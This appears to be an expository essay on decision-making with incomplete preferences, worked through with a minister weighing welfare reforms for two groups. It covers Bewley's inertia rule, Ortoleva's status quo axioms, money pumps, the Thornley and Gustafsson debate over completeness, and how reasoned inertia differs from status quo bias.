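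Ortoleva derives a set of probabilities from these axioms by defining a relation in which *g* is better than *f* if the agent would leave *f* for *g*. This relation can be incomplete, because the agent may keep *f* when *f* is the status quo and keep *g* when *g* is. The axioms, together with continuity and a requirement that the agent move to any option that is better in every state, ensure that the relation meets the conditions of Bewley's theorem. The agent therefore leaves the status quo only for options that do at least as well under every probability distribution in some set, and better under at least one.

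The axioms so far leave the second stage fairly open. If the ranking without a status quo also satisfies independence, the agent uses a single distribution from the interior of the set. The minister would then use a single weight strictly between 0.3 and 0.7. At *w* = 0.6, Reform 1 is worth 2 and Reform 3 is worth 1, so the minister adopts Reform 1, but would adopt Reform 3 at any weight below 0.5.

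Ortoleva also considers agents who dislike uncertainty even when they have no status quo. These agents choose the passing option with the highest worst-case value over a smaller set inside the larger one. If the minister's smaller range is 0.4 to 0.6, both reforms are worth 1 at worst and the tie remains. If it is 0.4 to 0.65, Reform 1 is still worth 1 at worst, but Reform 3 is worth only 0.75.

A minister might prefer to compare worst-case gains over the full range, which are 0.5 for both reforms. With a status quo of (0, 0), this differs from Ortoleva's method only in the range used. From (2, 11), however, Reform 1 leads to (6, 10) and Reform 3 to (1, 15). Ortoleva's method picks (6, 10), the more equal outcome, because its worst-case value over weights from 0.4 to 0.6 is 7.6, compared with 6.6 for (1, 15). The worst-case gains over the full range are still tied at 0.5. Comparing gains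 also violates status quo irrelevance. If the starting point had been (1, 9), the same two outcomes would have had worst-case gains of 2.2 and 1.8, and the minister would have preferred (6, 10).

Status quo irrelevance is plausible when the status quo is terrible. In Ortoleva's example, someone whose status quo is to eat pet food can go to a French or an Italian restaurant, and the pet food should not affect which restaurant they choose. Masatlioglu and Ok, who use a similar axiom, point out a harder case. Someone with a job in New York has offers in Boston and San Diego and would accept either, but living on the East Coast might still affect how they compare the two cities.

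A deeper objection applies to both theories. If the minister trusts a weight of 0.6 enough to choose between Reforms 1 and 3, it is unclear why that weight should not decide between Reform 2 and the status quo. Reform 2, the change of (+6, −4), is worth 2 at that weight. At 0.65 it would be the best of the four, at 2.5 against 2.25 for Reform 1, yet the minister would have to choose Reform 1. Ortoleva describes the agent as acting as if "scared" of making the wrong move. That may describe some investors well, but it is no reason for the minister to be more cautious about leaving the status quo than about choosing its replacement. The choice between replacements can matter just as much, since B ends up five units worse off under Reform 1 than under Reform 3.

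Ortoleva's application to finance shows that the status quo can affect the outcome even when nobody keeps it. Suppose a bond costs 9 and pays 10 for certain, while a share pays 14 in good times and 6 in bad times. Analysts put the probability of good times at 0.5, so the share also pays 10 on average. An investor accepts this estimate, but will leave the status quo of not investing only for an option that is better at every probability from 0.3 to 0.7. The investor will not pay 9 for the share, because at 0.3 it pays only 8.4 on average, and buys the bond instead. The investor will buy the share only if it costs less than 8.4, which means an expected return of over 19 per cent, compared with 11 per cent on the bond. The status quo therefore produces a risk premium even though the investor does not dislike risk and always invests.

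### Allowing any undominated option

A minister with incomplete preferences could choose any undominated option instead of following inertia. When all five options are available, that means any of the four reforms. Reform 4 is best when *w* is between 0.3 and 0.4, Reform 3 between 0.4 and 0.5, Reform 1 between 0.5 and 0.6, and Reform 2 between 0.6 and 0.7.

Inertia still excludes Reforms 2 and 4. This is awkward for its defenders, because the status quo is certain to go, yet comparison with it limits what can replace it. Defenders can answer that Reform 2 would leave B four units worse off than now, and that A's gain does not justify this on some acceptable weightings. But B also ends up five units worse off if the minister picks Reform 1 over Reform 3, and inertia does not rule that out. The answer therefore works only if a loss relative to the status quo matters more than an equally large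 loss relative to another available option.

Allowing undominated options also takes more computation, because the minister must compare the alternatives with one another. According to *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019), finding the undominated options among *k* takes up to k(k − 1) linear programs, or 20 for five options. Discarding each option as soon as another beats it reduces the number. In the best case, where the first option examined is the only undominated one, 2(k − 1) are enough, or eight for five options. The inertia test needs one comparison per alternative, or four in this case.

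A stricter alternative, known as E-admissibility, requires an option to be best under at least one admissible weighting. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules, notes that every option that meets this condition is also undominated. An undominated option can still fail the condition, as a fifth reform that gives each group one unit, and so is worth 1 at every weight, would show. No other reform beats it at every weight, since each falls below 1 somewhere in the range. But it is never the best option, because at every weight some other reform is worth at least 1.5. A minister who compared worst-case gains would nevertheless choose it, because it guarantees a gain of 1, while Reforms 1 and 3 guarantee only 0.5.

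This discrepancy can disappear if the minister can combine reforms. If each reform's effects are proportional to how much of it is carried out, half of Reform 1 and half of Reform 3 together give each group 1.5 units, which beats the fifth reform. Danan and colleagues prove a general result for policies whose outcomes have imprecise probabilities. They count an option as dominated if another is at least as good under every distribution in the set considered and better under at least one. Any option that is best under a distribution in the interior of the set is undominated. If every mixture of feasible options is also feasible, every undominated option is best under some distribution in the set. If finitely many linear constraints define the feasible options, the undominated options are exactly those that are best under some interior distribution.

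The minister can therefore find the undominated options by maximizing under one weight at a time. If all mixtures of the five original options are feasible, the undominated options form three line segments, from Reform 4 to Reform 3, from Reform 3 to Reform 1, and from Reform 1 to Reform 2. All the mixtures on the first segment are best at a weight of 0.4, those on the second at 0.5, and those on the third at 0.6. Inertia allows only part of this line. Starting from Reform 1, the minister can go almost a third of the way to Reform 2. At exactly a third, A gains about 4.67 and B loses 2, for a net value of zero at *w* = 0.3.

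### Completing the ranking

Instead of picking an undominated option arbitrarily, the minister could turn the incomplete ranking into a complete one. Danan and colleagues show that nearly every consistent way of doing this amounts to choosing how cautious to be about each option. The completed ranking has to be transitive, preserve every judgment on which all the distributions agree, and satisfy a mild continuity condition. It then ranks each option *f* by

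V(f) = α(f) × (lowest value of f) + (1 − α(f)) × (highest value of f),

where α(f), the degree of caution, lies between 0 and 1. If α is 1 for every option, the minister looks only at worst cases, much as in the precautionary principle. If α is 0, only best cases matter. The degree of caution can also differ between options, which is how a single weight fits the formula.

| Reform | Lowest value | Highest value | Value at w = 0.6 | Implied caution α |
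|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (+4, −1) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 (+6, −4) | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 (−1, +4) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 (−4, +6) | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |

"Caution" here means only how close an option's value is to the bottom of its range, so it can reflect partiality as easily as prudence. A minister who uses the weight 0.6 is three times as cautious in this sense about reforms that favour B as about reforms that favour A. The difference comes from giving A more weight, which people wouldn't normally call caution. A minister who wanted to treat the groups alike could set α to 0.5 for every reform. Reforms 1 and 3 would then be worth 1.5, and Reforms 2 and 4 would be worth 1.

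The degree of caution cannot vary arbitrarily from one option to another, because some choices reverse rankings on which every weighting agrees. If the minister is fully cautious about Reform 1 and not at all cautious about (+3, −1), Reform 1 is worth 0.5 and (+3, −1) is worth 1.8, even though Reform 1 gives A more and takes the same amount from B.

Inertia does not correspond to any of these complete rankings. When α is the same for every option, the minister moves from (0, 0) to Reform 2 if α is below 0.75 and from Reform 2 to (0, 0) if it is above 0.75. Under inertia, the minister makes neither move. Inertia does not require setting a degree of caution, but the result may depend on the order in which offers arrive.

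### Comparing ranges of values

Under a more conservative test, an alternative replaces the status quo only if its lowest expected utility is above the status quo's highest. In *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022) study agents who choose this way. The two expected utilities can be calculated from different sets of probabilities. For instance, a doctor comparing a new medical treatment with the usual one might consider a wider set of possibilities for the new treatment.

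*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) proposes a more permissive test, which compares two options' worst cases with each other and their best cases with each other. When all three tests use the same set of probabilities, the twofold test ranks the fewest pairs of options, Bewley's ranks more, and this one ranks the most. The table treats welfare weights like probabilities and applies all three tests to the legal default in the aquifer case, (2, 11), whose value ranges from 4.7 to 8.3.

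| Alternative | Lowest gain | Range of values | Inertia test | Twofold test | Worst with worst, best with best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 12) | +1.0 | 5.7 to 9.3 | passes | fails | passes |
| (6, 10) | +0.5 | 7.2 to 8.8 | passes | fails | passes |
| Reservoir (8, 7) | −1.0 | 7.3 to 7.7 | fails | fails | fails |
| (12, 3) | −2.6 | 5.7 to 9.3 | fails | fails | passes |

The alternative (3, 12) gives each group one more unit than the status quo, but it fails the twofold test because the two ranges overlap. The more permissive test has the opposite problem. Option (12, 3) passes even though B loses eight units, because its range is the same as that of (3, 12). Both tests compare only the ends of each range, regardless of which weights produce them.

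Echenique and colleagues use the twofold test to model people who know the range of results each option could bring but cannot work out how those results depend on the state of the world. Their main application is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid, and Bewley's agent would recognize this by comparing the bids under each probability distribution. An agent who uses the twofold test may find an interval of bids around the true value undominated. If every distribution is admissible, the test rules out no bids.

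A minister who knows what each option does for each group has no such difficulty and should subtract first. The twofold test makes more sense when separate teams have forecast the two options and reported only ranges. It is also a useful quick filter, since an option whose highest value is below another's lowest value must be dominated.

Another drawback of using the twofold test for welfare weights is that it makes an unequal status quo harder to leave. When both groups have the same welfare, the status quo has the same value at every weight, and the twofold test coincides with the inertia test. The more unequal the groups are, the wider the status quo's range of values is and the further the top of that range is above the value at equal weights. The change (+4, −1) passes the twofold test from (4, 8), where it leads to the reservoir's (8, 7), because 7.3 exceeds 6.8. The same change fails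 from (2, 11), although A is poorer there and the change narrows the gap.

Echenique and colleagues also consider agents who are pessimistic about both options but use a wider set for the alternative. This can produce a much weaker test. If the council used weights from 0.4 to 0.6 for the status quo and from 0.3 to 0.7 for the alternatives, the status quo would be worth 5.6 at worst, and all four alternatives in the table would pass.

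### Putting off the choice

The status quo may be one of the options, or it may be having none of them yet. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias* (Gerasimou, 2015) gives the example of a consumer choosing between insurance policies, who may already hold one or may be uninsured. In its model, a consumer who holds a policy switches only to a better one that no other available policy beats. This is the inertia rule with the extra step of discarding beaten options. An uninsured consumer chooses a policy that beats at least one other and that none of the others beats, or puts off the choice if no two policies are comparable.

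The distinction matters when Reforms 1 and 3 are the only proposals. If the minister treats (0, 0) as an option with known effects on welfare, both reforms beat it and the minister should adopt one of them. If the minister treats it as not having chosen yet, the two reforms are unranked and the minister defers, even though either would be an improvement. Adding the inferior reform (+3, −1) would end the deadlock in favour of Reform 1, which beats it, while Reform 3 does not. Experimenters have found that people respond to inferior options in this way, but the extra proposal gives the minister no new reason to favour A. In public policy, someone can nearly always forecast the consequences of doing nothing, so it should usually count as an option.

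Gerasimou's agent also differs from Masatlioglu and Ok's in how far the status quo can influence a choice. Masatlioglu and Ok allow an agent to keep the status quo even if he would strictly prefer the alternative when neither option is the status quo. Gerasimou rules this out, because his agent has one set of preferences that does not change with the status quo, and stays put only when those preferences give him no reason to move. If the preferences are complete, the agent chooses the best option. This is closer to Bewley's theory, in which inertia comes from gaps in the agent's ranking and disappears when the ranking is complete.

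Some rules keep the default even more often. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes one under which a person moves only to an option that is better than every other option in every relevant respect. A family choosing a home would stay in its present house unless one house was better than all the others on every attribute. Under this rule, applied to the minister's weightings, the minister would adopt Reform 1 if it were the only proposal. If Reform 3, which is also good, were available too, the minister would keep (0, 0) and both groups would get nothing.

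## Applying the rule to a series of offers

A minister may have to answer one reform proposal without knowing what the next will be. Treating unranked options as interchangeable can then leave both groups worse off. Suppose that Reform 1, (+4, −1), is in force and that the acceptable weights on A range from 0.3 to 0.7 as before. Someone proposes replacing it with Reform 2, (+6, −4). The swap changes welfare by (+2, −3), which is worth −1.5 at *w* = 0.3 and +0.5 at *w* = 0.7. The minister cannot rank the two reforms, sees no reason to refuse, and agrees. Someone then proposes replacing Reform 2 with (+3.5, −1.5). This swap is worth +1 at *w* = 0.3 and −1 at *w* = 0.7, so the minister agrees again. Both groups now have half a unit less than they had under Reform 1.

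This is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that leaves the agent worse off than at the start by its own standards. The same two swaps can be repeated because only the changes in welfare matter, and each further round leaves both groups another half unit worse off. After eight rounds in all, the outcome is (0, −5). A has lost all of its gain from Reform 1, and B is five units worse off than before any reform.

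### Why inertia stops the pump

A minister who follows the inertia rule refuses the first swap, because Reform 2 does not beat Reform 1. The same protection extends to any series of offers. Write V(x, w) for the value of option *x* at weight *w*, and suppose the minister starts with x₀ and accepts x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. Under the rule, each accepted option is worth more than the one before it at every admissible weight. Adding up the steps gives

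V(xₙ, w) − V(x₀, w) = [V(x₁, w) − V(x₀, w)] + … + [V(xₙ, w) − V(xₙ₋₁, w)] > 0,

since every bracket is above zero. This is true for each admissible *w*, so the final option beats the starting one. No series of accepted swaps can bring the minister back to the start, let alone to something worse. The argument works equally well with more than two groups, or with probabilities in place of weights.

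The minister also never refuses an offer that beats the final option. Suppose the minister refused *y* while *x* was in force, and *y* beats the final option. The final option either is *x* or beats *x*, so *y* must also beat *x*, and the minister would have accepted *y*. This requires no memory or foresight, because the minister only compares the current offer with the current policy.

The proof assumes that the admissible set stays fixed, that each accepted option becomes the new status quo, and that the minister compares every offer with the option in force. A minister who kept comparing offers with the original (0, 0) would lose part of the protection. With Reform 1 in force, that minister would replace it with (+3, −1), because the lowest gain over (0, 0) is 0.2, even though A would lose a unit relative to Reform 1 and B would gain nothing. Every accepted option would still beat (0,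 0), so the losses could never exceed the gains from earlier reforms.

The comparison must also include any losses from making the swap. If negotiating Reform 1 took 0.6 units from each group, its net effect would be (+3.4, −1.6). That is worth −0.1 at *w* = 0.3, so the reform would fail. The proof covers only losses from accepted swaps. The farmers in the aquifer case can fall from (10, 10) to (4, 8) without the council accepting anything.

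### Choices that go round in a circle

An observer who saw only the minister's choices might still think they were irrational. If (+3.5, −1.5) is in force, the minister keeps it when offered Reform 2. If Reform 2 is in force, the minister keeps it when offered Reform 1. But between Reform 1 and (+3.5, −1.5), the minister picks Reform 1 whichever is in force. So the minister chooses (+3.5, −1.5) over Reform 2, Reform 2 over Reform 1, and Reform 1 over (+3.5, −1.5).

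A circle of strict preferences is a classic sign of irrationality, because the agent will pay for each step around it. The minister's circle is harmless because exploiting it would require the minister to trade one unranked option for another, and the minister keeps the current option instead.

*Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler 2005) defends choices of this kind, and the book *The Rationality of Choice* (Mandler 2025) extends the argument to government policy. Mandler distinguishes preferences as judgments about welfare, which can be incomplete, from preferences as choices, which can be intransitive when made in sequence. In either case, Mandler argues, agents can avoid harm by keeping the status quo until someone offers them something unambiguously better. If that is right, economists cannot defend completeness by saying that people always choose something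 and then defend transitivity by saying that intransitive people lose money, because the first defense is about choices, which can be intransitive without any loss.

The same idea bears on a dispute in ethics over whether "better than" is transitive. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels claim that it is not. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, suggests that rational agents may regard some options as incommensurate in value and keep the status quo as a reasonable heuristic. On this view, a circle of choices like the minister's is not evidence that "better than" fails to be transitive.

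The protection has limits, however, and even the minister's simple reforms are enough to show some of them.

### The order of the offers

Suppose (0, 0) is in force and Reforms 1 and 3 are offered one after the other. The minister adopts whichever comes first and then keeps it, because neither reform beats the other. Whoever sets the order of the offers therefore decides which group gains four units and which loses one.

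*Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu 2021) studies this procedure in general. A decision maker works through a list, compares each new alternative with the current choice, and keeps the current choice whenever the two are incomparable. Mu characterizes the choices that can result and all the preferences that could explain a given set of choices.

The proof shows that the final option must beat the starting one, so an agenda setter cannot lead the minister from (0, 0) to Reform 2 or Reform 4 with any order of offers. But an agenda setter who dislikes both Reform 1 and Reform 3 can block them by first offering a small concession of one unit to each group. The minister accepts this offer and then stays at (+1, +1), because neither Reform 1 nor Reform 3 beats it, although it is not the best option at any weight.

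### Reforms that pass only together

Inertia can forgo gains by keeping an agent from learning about the alternatives. It can also make an agent with nothing left to learn miss a certain gain. A minister who considers reforms 2 and 4 one at a time refuses both, because each is worth −1 at its worst, and stays at (0, 0). If their effects add up, adopting both gives (+2, +2), which is worth 2 at every weight.

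A minister with one exact weight would not make this mistake. At any given weight, the values of the two reforms add up to 2, so a minister who adopts every reform with a positive value gets at least 2 in total. A minister with a range of weights rejects Reform 2 because it is worse than the status quo at a weight of 0.3, and rejects Reform 4 because it is worse at 0.7, even though the package is better than the status quo at both weights.

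Considering reforms in packages solves this but lets sponsors add harmful riders. A sponsor of Reform 1 could attach a clause that leaves each group 0.2 units worse off. The bundle, (+3.8, −1.2), still passes, with a lowest gain of 0.3, even though Reform 1 alone beats it. The minister should therefore compare a package with its parts as well as with the status quo, and drop any clause if the package without it beats the full package.

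### When the weights move

The proof also depends on the admissible set staying the same. Suppose that the status quo is (0, 0) and a minister accepts only weights on A from 0.6 to 0.7. Reform 2 is worth at least 2 over this range, so the minister adopts it. After an election, a new minister accepts only weights from 0.2 to 0.3, and someone offers to replace Reform 2 with (−0.5, −0.5). The change is (−6.5, +3.5), which is worth 1.5 at *w* = 0.2 and 0.5 at *w* = 0.3, so the new minister accepts. Both ministers have followed the rule, but both groups are worse off than at the start.

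Two ministers with the single weights 0.65 and 0.25 would make the same choices, so incompleteness does not cause this. Wide ranges help because they make it more likely that at least one weight stays admissible throughout. If one does, every accepted swap raises the value at that weight, so the series cannot end with both groups worse off. If the first minister had accepted weights from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second weights from 0.3 to 0.5, the second swap would have been worth −1.5 at *w* = 0.5, and the second minister would have refused it.

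The same damage can occur even when each range overlaps with the next. Suppose a third minister serves between the other two, with a range from 0.3 to 0.6 and no offers to consider. Each range now shares a weight with the next, but no weight belongs to all three, and the same two swaps still happen. Slow drift can therefore do as much damage as a sudden reversal. A range that only narrows as evidence comes in is safe, since any weight admissible at the end was admissible throughout.

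### Judging whole plans

If the minister knows what offers are coming, the obvious remedy is to compare complete plans. Bewley (1987), in *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems*, extended the theory to an agent who chooses among programs of action over time. A program is "maximal" if no other program is preferred to it, which is the same idea as an undominated option. With Reforms 2 and 4 on the way, the minister has four plans: neither reform, either one alone, or both. Adopting both is the only plan that beats adopting neither, (0, 0). Adopting neither is therefore not maximal, and the inertia rule, applied to plans, selects adopting both.

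Comparing plans also reduces the agenda setter's power. A minister who knows that (+1, +1), Reform 1 and Reform 3 are all coming can see that accepting the small concession would block the other two. All three beat the status quo, so the minister still needs a way to choose among them, but the order in which they arrive no longer determines the choice.

Bewley showed that an agent may not need a full plan for every contingency, which seems hopeless for a government to make. In certain circumstances, the agent can follow a maximal program by solving a limited problem every period, without considering what might happen in the far future. The agent could leave out improbable events too. Someone who decided this way would behave much like a satisficer, who looks for a good enough option instead of the best one. Dynamic programming is the standard method for solving problems over time, and Bewley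 also developed a counterpart for incomplete preferences, called "maxmin programming".

The minister must also be able to finish the plan. Suppose Reform 2 takes effect this year and Reform 4 is due next year. By then the outcome in force is (+6, −4), and adding Reform 4 is a change of (−4, +6), worth −1 at *w* = 0.7. A minister who applies inertia again at that point will refuse Reform 4, leaving B with the loss from Reform 2. The solution is to treat the plan as the status quo. If one law enacts both reforms with their starting dates, Reform 4 takes effect unless someone repeals it. Repeal must then pass the test, and it fails because it is worth −3 at *w* = 0.3.

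### Remembering what one refused

An agent can avoid the pump without favouring the status quo. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes that an agent who has turned down an option should never later choose anything worse than it. Under this rule, the minister in the opening example could move from Reform 1 to Reform 2, but would then refuse (+3.5, −1.5) because it is worse than Reform 1.

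Writers on AI safety have often said that certain theorems show an advanced artificial agent must act as if it maximized expected utility, because otherwise it would pursue strategies worse than others available to it. Thornley replies that no such theorem exists, and that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid these strategies by following the policy of remembering.

Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its own preferences, provided that strict preferences are transitive and that the agent knows the offers in advance and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down *a* and must now choose between *b* and *c*. The policy goes against a preference only if it forbids *b* because *b* is worse than *a*, and so forces the agent to take *c*, which is worse than *b*. By transitivity, *c* is then also worse than *a*. An agent that looked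 ahead would not have turned down *a* for a choice between two worse options.

An agent without foresight can end up with only options that the policy forbids. Suppose the minister gives up Reform 1 for Reform 2, and a court then strikes down Reform 2 and leaves a choice between (+3.5, −1.5) and (+3, −1). Reform 1 is better than both at every weight, so the policy permits neither, but the minister has to pick one. This loss comes from not knowing what the court would do, and an agent with complete preferences could suffer it too.

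Sami Petersen developed a related rule for whole plans, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent rules out every remaining plan that is worse than another, and then every plan exactly as good as one it has ruled out. It may follow any of the others, as long as no rival plan was better when the agent last had access to both. Petersen proves that an agent with stable preferences who follows this rule through a series of foreseen choices will neither accept a sure loss nor pass up a sure gain, even if chance events lie ahead. The rule never requires the agent to choose against a strict preference.

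The table compares these remedies when the minister knows the offers in advance and the weights stay between 0.3 and 0.7. The last column applies to both Thornley's policy and Petersen's rule.

| Starting point and offers | Inertia, one offer at a time | Inertia applied to plans | Excluding whatever an earlier option beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform 1; then Reform 2, then (+3.5, −1.5) | Reform 1 | Reform 1 | Reform 1 or 2 |
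| (0, 0); Reform 1, then Reform 3 | Reform 1 | Reform 1 or 3 | Reform 1 or 3 |
| (0, 0); Reform 2, then Reform 4, which can be combined | (0, 0) | (+2, +2) | (+2, +2), or Reform 2 or 4 alone |

The last column allows the most freedom, which has both a benefit and a drawback in the third row. An agent who avoids only what earlier options beat can adopt Reform 2 alone, leaving B four units worse off. This agent can be sure only of not ending up with something worse than the starting point, whereas under either form of inertia the minister ends up with the starting point or something that beats it.

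Remembering past options also works badly when the weights shift. When the new minister, whose weights run from 0.2 to 0.3, is offered (−0.5, −0.5) in place of Reform 2, Thornley's policy would forbid the swap because the government once gave up (0, 0), which is better than (−0.5, −0.5). But (0, 0) is no longer available, and Reform 2 is now worse than (−0.5, −0.5) at every weight the minister accepts. Refusing would keep the record consistent but leave in place a policy that the minister regards as worse. The error was moving back and forth between incompatible sets of weights, and no rule for answering offers can undo it at this stage.

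When offers are unforeseen, earlier choices can also start to determine later ones. If the minister gives up Reform 1 for Reform 2 and then receives an unexpected offer of (+3.5, −1.5), a rule that still takes Reform 1 into account requires keeping Reform 2, even though the minister cannot rank Reform 2 against the new offer. After many such offers, the minister might behave almost like someone with a complete ranking. Petersen proves that some choices always remain open, at least as many as there are classes of mutually comparable options. But that result assumes that comparability is transitive, which fails for the minister, who can rank (0, 0) against both Reform 1 and Reform 3 but cannot rank those two reforms against each other.

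### The case that incompleteness is irrational

All these policies tell an agent how to act with incomplete preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that a rational agent would not have incomplete preferences. His main premise is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. He adds that if a set of preferences would force an agent to do this in even one possible situation, however unlikely, the preferences are irrational in every situation.

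The swaps from Reform 1 to Reform 2 and then to (+3.5, −1.5) have the form of Gustafsson's "Single-Souring Money Pump". Gustafsson grants that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the agent might stop at Reform 2, and the exploiter would then have made an ordinary trade. He uses it to identify which swap is irrational. An agent who makes both swaps ends up with something worse than Reform 1, so at least one swap was irrational. The second was not, because Reform 1 was no longer available and the agent had no preference between the remaining options, so the first must have been. Whether a choice is rational now cannot depend on what the agent will do later, so the first swap is irrational even for an agent who then keeps Reform 2.

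Agents with incomplete preferences should therefore not pass up an option for a path that might lead to something worse and cannot lead to anything better. This precaution blocks the simple pump, but Gustafsson uses it against the agent in his "Precaution Money Pump". The agent starts with Reform 1 and knows that up to four offers are coming. Accepting any of them ends the series, and refusing them all means keeping Reform 1. The figures here apply his scheme to the minister.

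| Step | Offer | What a cautious agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+3.5, −1.5) | must accept |
| 2 | (+3, −2) | accept or refuse |
| 3 | Reform 2, (+6, −4) | must accept |
| 4 | (+5.8, −4.2) | accept or refuse |

The reasoning runs backwards from step 4, where the offer and Reform 1 are unranked, so the agent may take either. At step 3, refusing might therefore lead to (+5.8, −4.2), which is worse than Reform 2, and cannot lead to anything better than Reform 2, so Precaution requires the agent to accept. At step 2, the agent is in effect choosing between (+3, −2) and Reform 2, which are unranked, so it may choose either. At step 1, refusing might therefore lead to (+3, −2), which is worse than (+3.5, −1.5), and cannot lead to anything better than (+3.5, −1.5). The agent therefore accepts (+3.5, −1.5), which leaves both groups half a unit worse off than if it had refused every offer. Gustafsson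 notes that an exploiter could extend the scheme backwards and charge a large sum at the first step.

A minister who follows inertia refuses all four offers and keeps Reform 1. The minister knows this from the beginning, so there is no risk of ending up with (+5.8, −4.2) and no need for precaution. Gustafsson anticipates this kind of reply from an agent who is certain to follow some tie-breaking rule. He answers that his argument assumes nothing about what the agent expects to do, and requires only that taking (+5.8, −4.2) at step 4 would not be irrational. To escape the argument, the agent must hold that breaking the rule would be irrational, and not just a departure from habit.

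Gustafsson considers a policy he calls the Conservative Approach, under which agents who have adopted a plan follow it unless they prefer not to. This resembles inertia with the plan as the status quo. He concedes that the policy never makes agents choose against their preferences, and that it would block the Precaution Money Pump if rationality required it. But he finds it hard to see why rationality would. When the agent made the plan, the reason not to aim for (+5.8, −4.2) was that Reform 2 was available and better. Reform 2 is no longer available at step 4, so caring about it then would be like spending more money because of a sunk cost.

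This objection is stronger against remembering than against inertia. Thornley's agent refuses (+5.8, −4.2) because of an option that no longer exists. The minister refuses it because it does not beat Reform 1, which is still in force, and would do so even without knowing about the offer of Reform 2. So inertia does not obviously violate Gustafsson's principle that only the part of the decision still ahead should matter. But it conflicts with his stricter view that only the agent's preference between the remaining options should guide the choice, since under inertia it also matters which of them is in force. Even the charge about sunk costs is open to dispute, since *Choices without preferences* (2025) includes the sunk cost effect in its rational analysis of decisions with incomplete preferences.

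Thornley answers that the money-pump argument for completeness works only if agents do not adopt policies like his, and that they have good reason to adopt them. Following such a policy never makes them worse off by their own preferences, and it protects them from every pump of this kind. Gustafsson asks whether an agent at step 4 would be irrational to deviate, while Thornley asks whether a capable agent would let itself reach that point without a policy. Thornley's question matters more for a government. A legislature can write inertia into its procedures because inertia prevents losses, without showing that a minister who broke the rule at step 4 would be irrational at that moment.

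Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, the standard independence axiom and continuity all assume completeness, so they fail if the argument for completeness fails. His argument against circles of strict preference would still hold, but it doesn't count against the minister, because "beats" can never form a circle.

Gustafsson also denies that completeness is too demanding, since an agent need only be disposed to rank any two options when comparing them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. This would help if the minister had not yet compared Reforms 1 and 2. But the minister has compared them at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, and could rank them only by discarding some weights that still seem acceptable.

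## Telling reasoned inertia from status quo bias

A minister's refusal of Reform 2, (+6, −4), does not show why the minister refused it. The minister may have checked the reform at every weight on A from 0.3 to 0.7 and found it unranked against the status quo, or may simply dislike change. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. By this definition, keeping the status quo over an unranked alternative need not be biased, so a critic who alleges bias needs more evidence than the refusal.

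### Other reasons for staying put

The best-known psychological explanation of status quo bias is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equally large gains. Bostrom and Ord illustrate it with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. Given this description, 72 per cent of people chose the certain option. Only 22 per cent chose it when the experimenters described the same programmes by how many people would die. Most changes of policy involve some loss, so people who give losses too much weight will tend to keep the present policy.

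People may also fear regret, because a change that turns out badly can feel worse than an equally bad result of staying put. Omission bias is a preference for a harm from doing nothing over a smaller harm from acting. *The psychology of doing nothing*, a research review, identifies anticipated regret and difficulty selecting an option as important causes of decision avoidance. Some people also never look at the alternatives.

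These responses are not always mistakes. In another experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90 per cent kept what they had instead of swapping. Bostrom and Ord concede that the students may have become attached to their gifts, which would make keeping them reasonable. The minister cannot use this defence, because the minister's task is to judge what is good for A and B.

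### What further offers can reveal

Three more offers would help show why the minister keeps (0, 0). The first is a gain of 0.2 units for each group, which beats the status quo, so a minister acting from reasoned inertia should accept it. The second is Reform 2 with an extra half unit for each group, which is still unranked against the status quo. The third is a proposal to return to (0, 0) when Reform 2 is already in force.

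| Why the minister keeps (0, 0) | Accepts (+0.2, +0.2)? | Accepts (+6.5, −3.5)? | Goes back from Reform 2 to (0, 0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options are unranked (weights from 0.3 to 0.7) | yes | no | no |
| Reform 2 seems worse (weight 0.3) | yes | no | yes |
| The options seem equally good (weight 0.4) | yes | yes | no |
| Habit (weight 0.5, with a bonus of 2 for whatever is in force) | no | no | no |
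| Inattention | no | no | no |
| Loss aversion (weight 0.5, with losses counting 7/3 times as much as gains) | yes | no | no |

A minister who accepts the small gain is paying attention and does not have a strong habit of refusing. If the minister refuses it, an observer should first ask whether the change has drawbacks that the figures omit. Refusing the improved version of Reform 2 shows that the minister did not consider the original as good as the status quo. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, show more generally that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecision by choices alone. Refusing to go back to (0, 0) shows that the minister does not think it is the better policy.

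Loss aversion produces the same three answers as reasoned inertia, and further offers of this kind would not distinguish them. A minister who gives both groups a weight of 0.5 but multiplies each loss by 7/3 accepts a change only if the gain is more than 7/3 times the loss. The inertia rule with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 has the same threshold. The two rules also match for many people if the loss factor equals *k*, the limit on how many times as much one person's welfare may count as another's.

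One way to separate them is to remove the status quo. Suppose a new province must start with a policy that gives A and B either (10, 10) or (16, 6). The second differs from the first by (+6, −4), but neither is in force, so neither group has anything to lose. The loss-averse minister uses the weight 0.5 and picks (16, 6), while the undecided minister still cannot rank the two policies.

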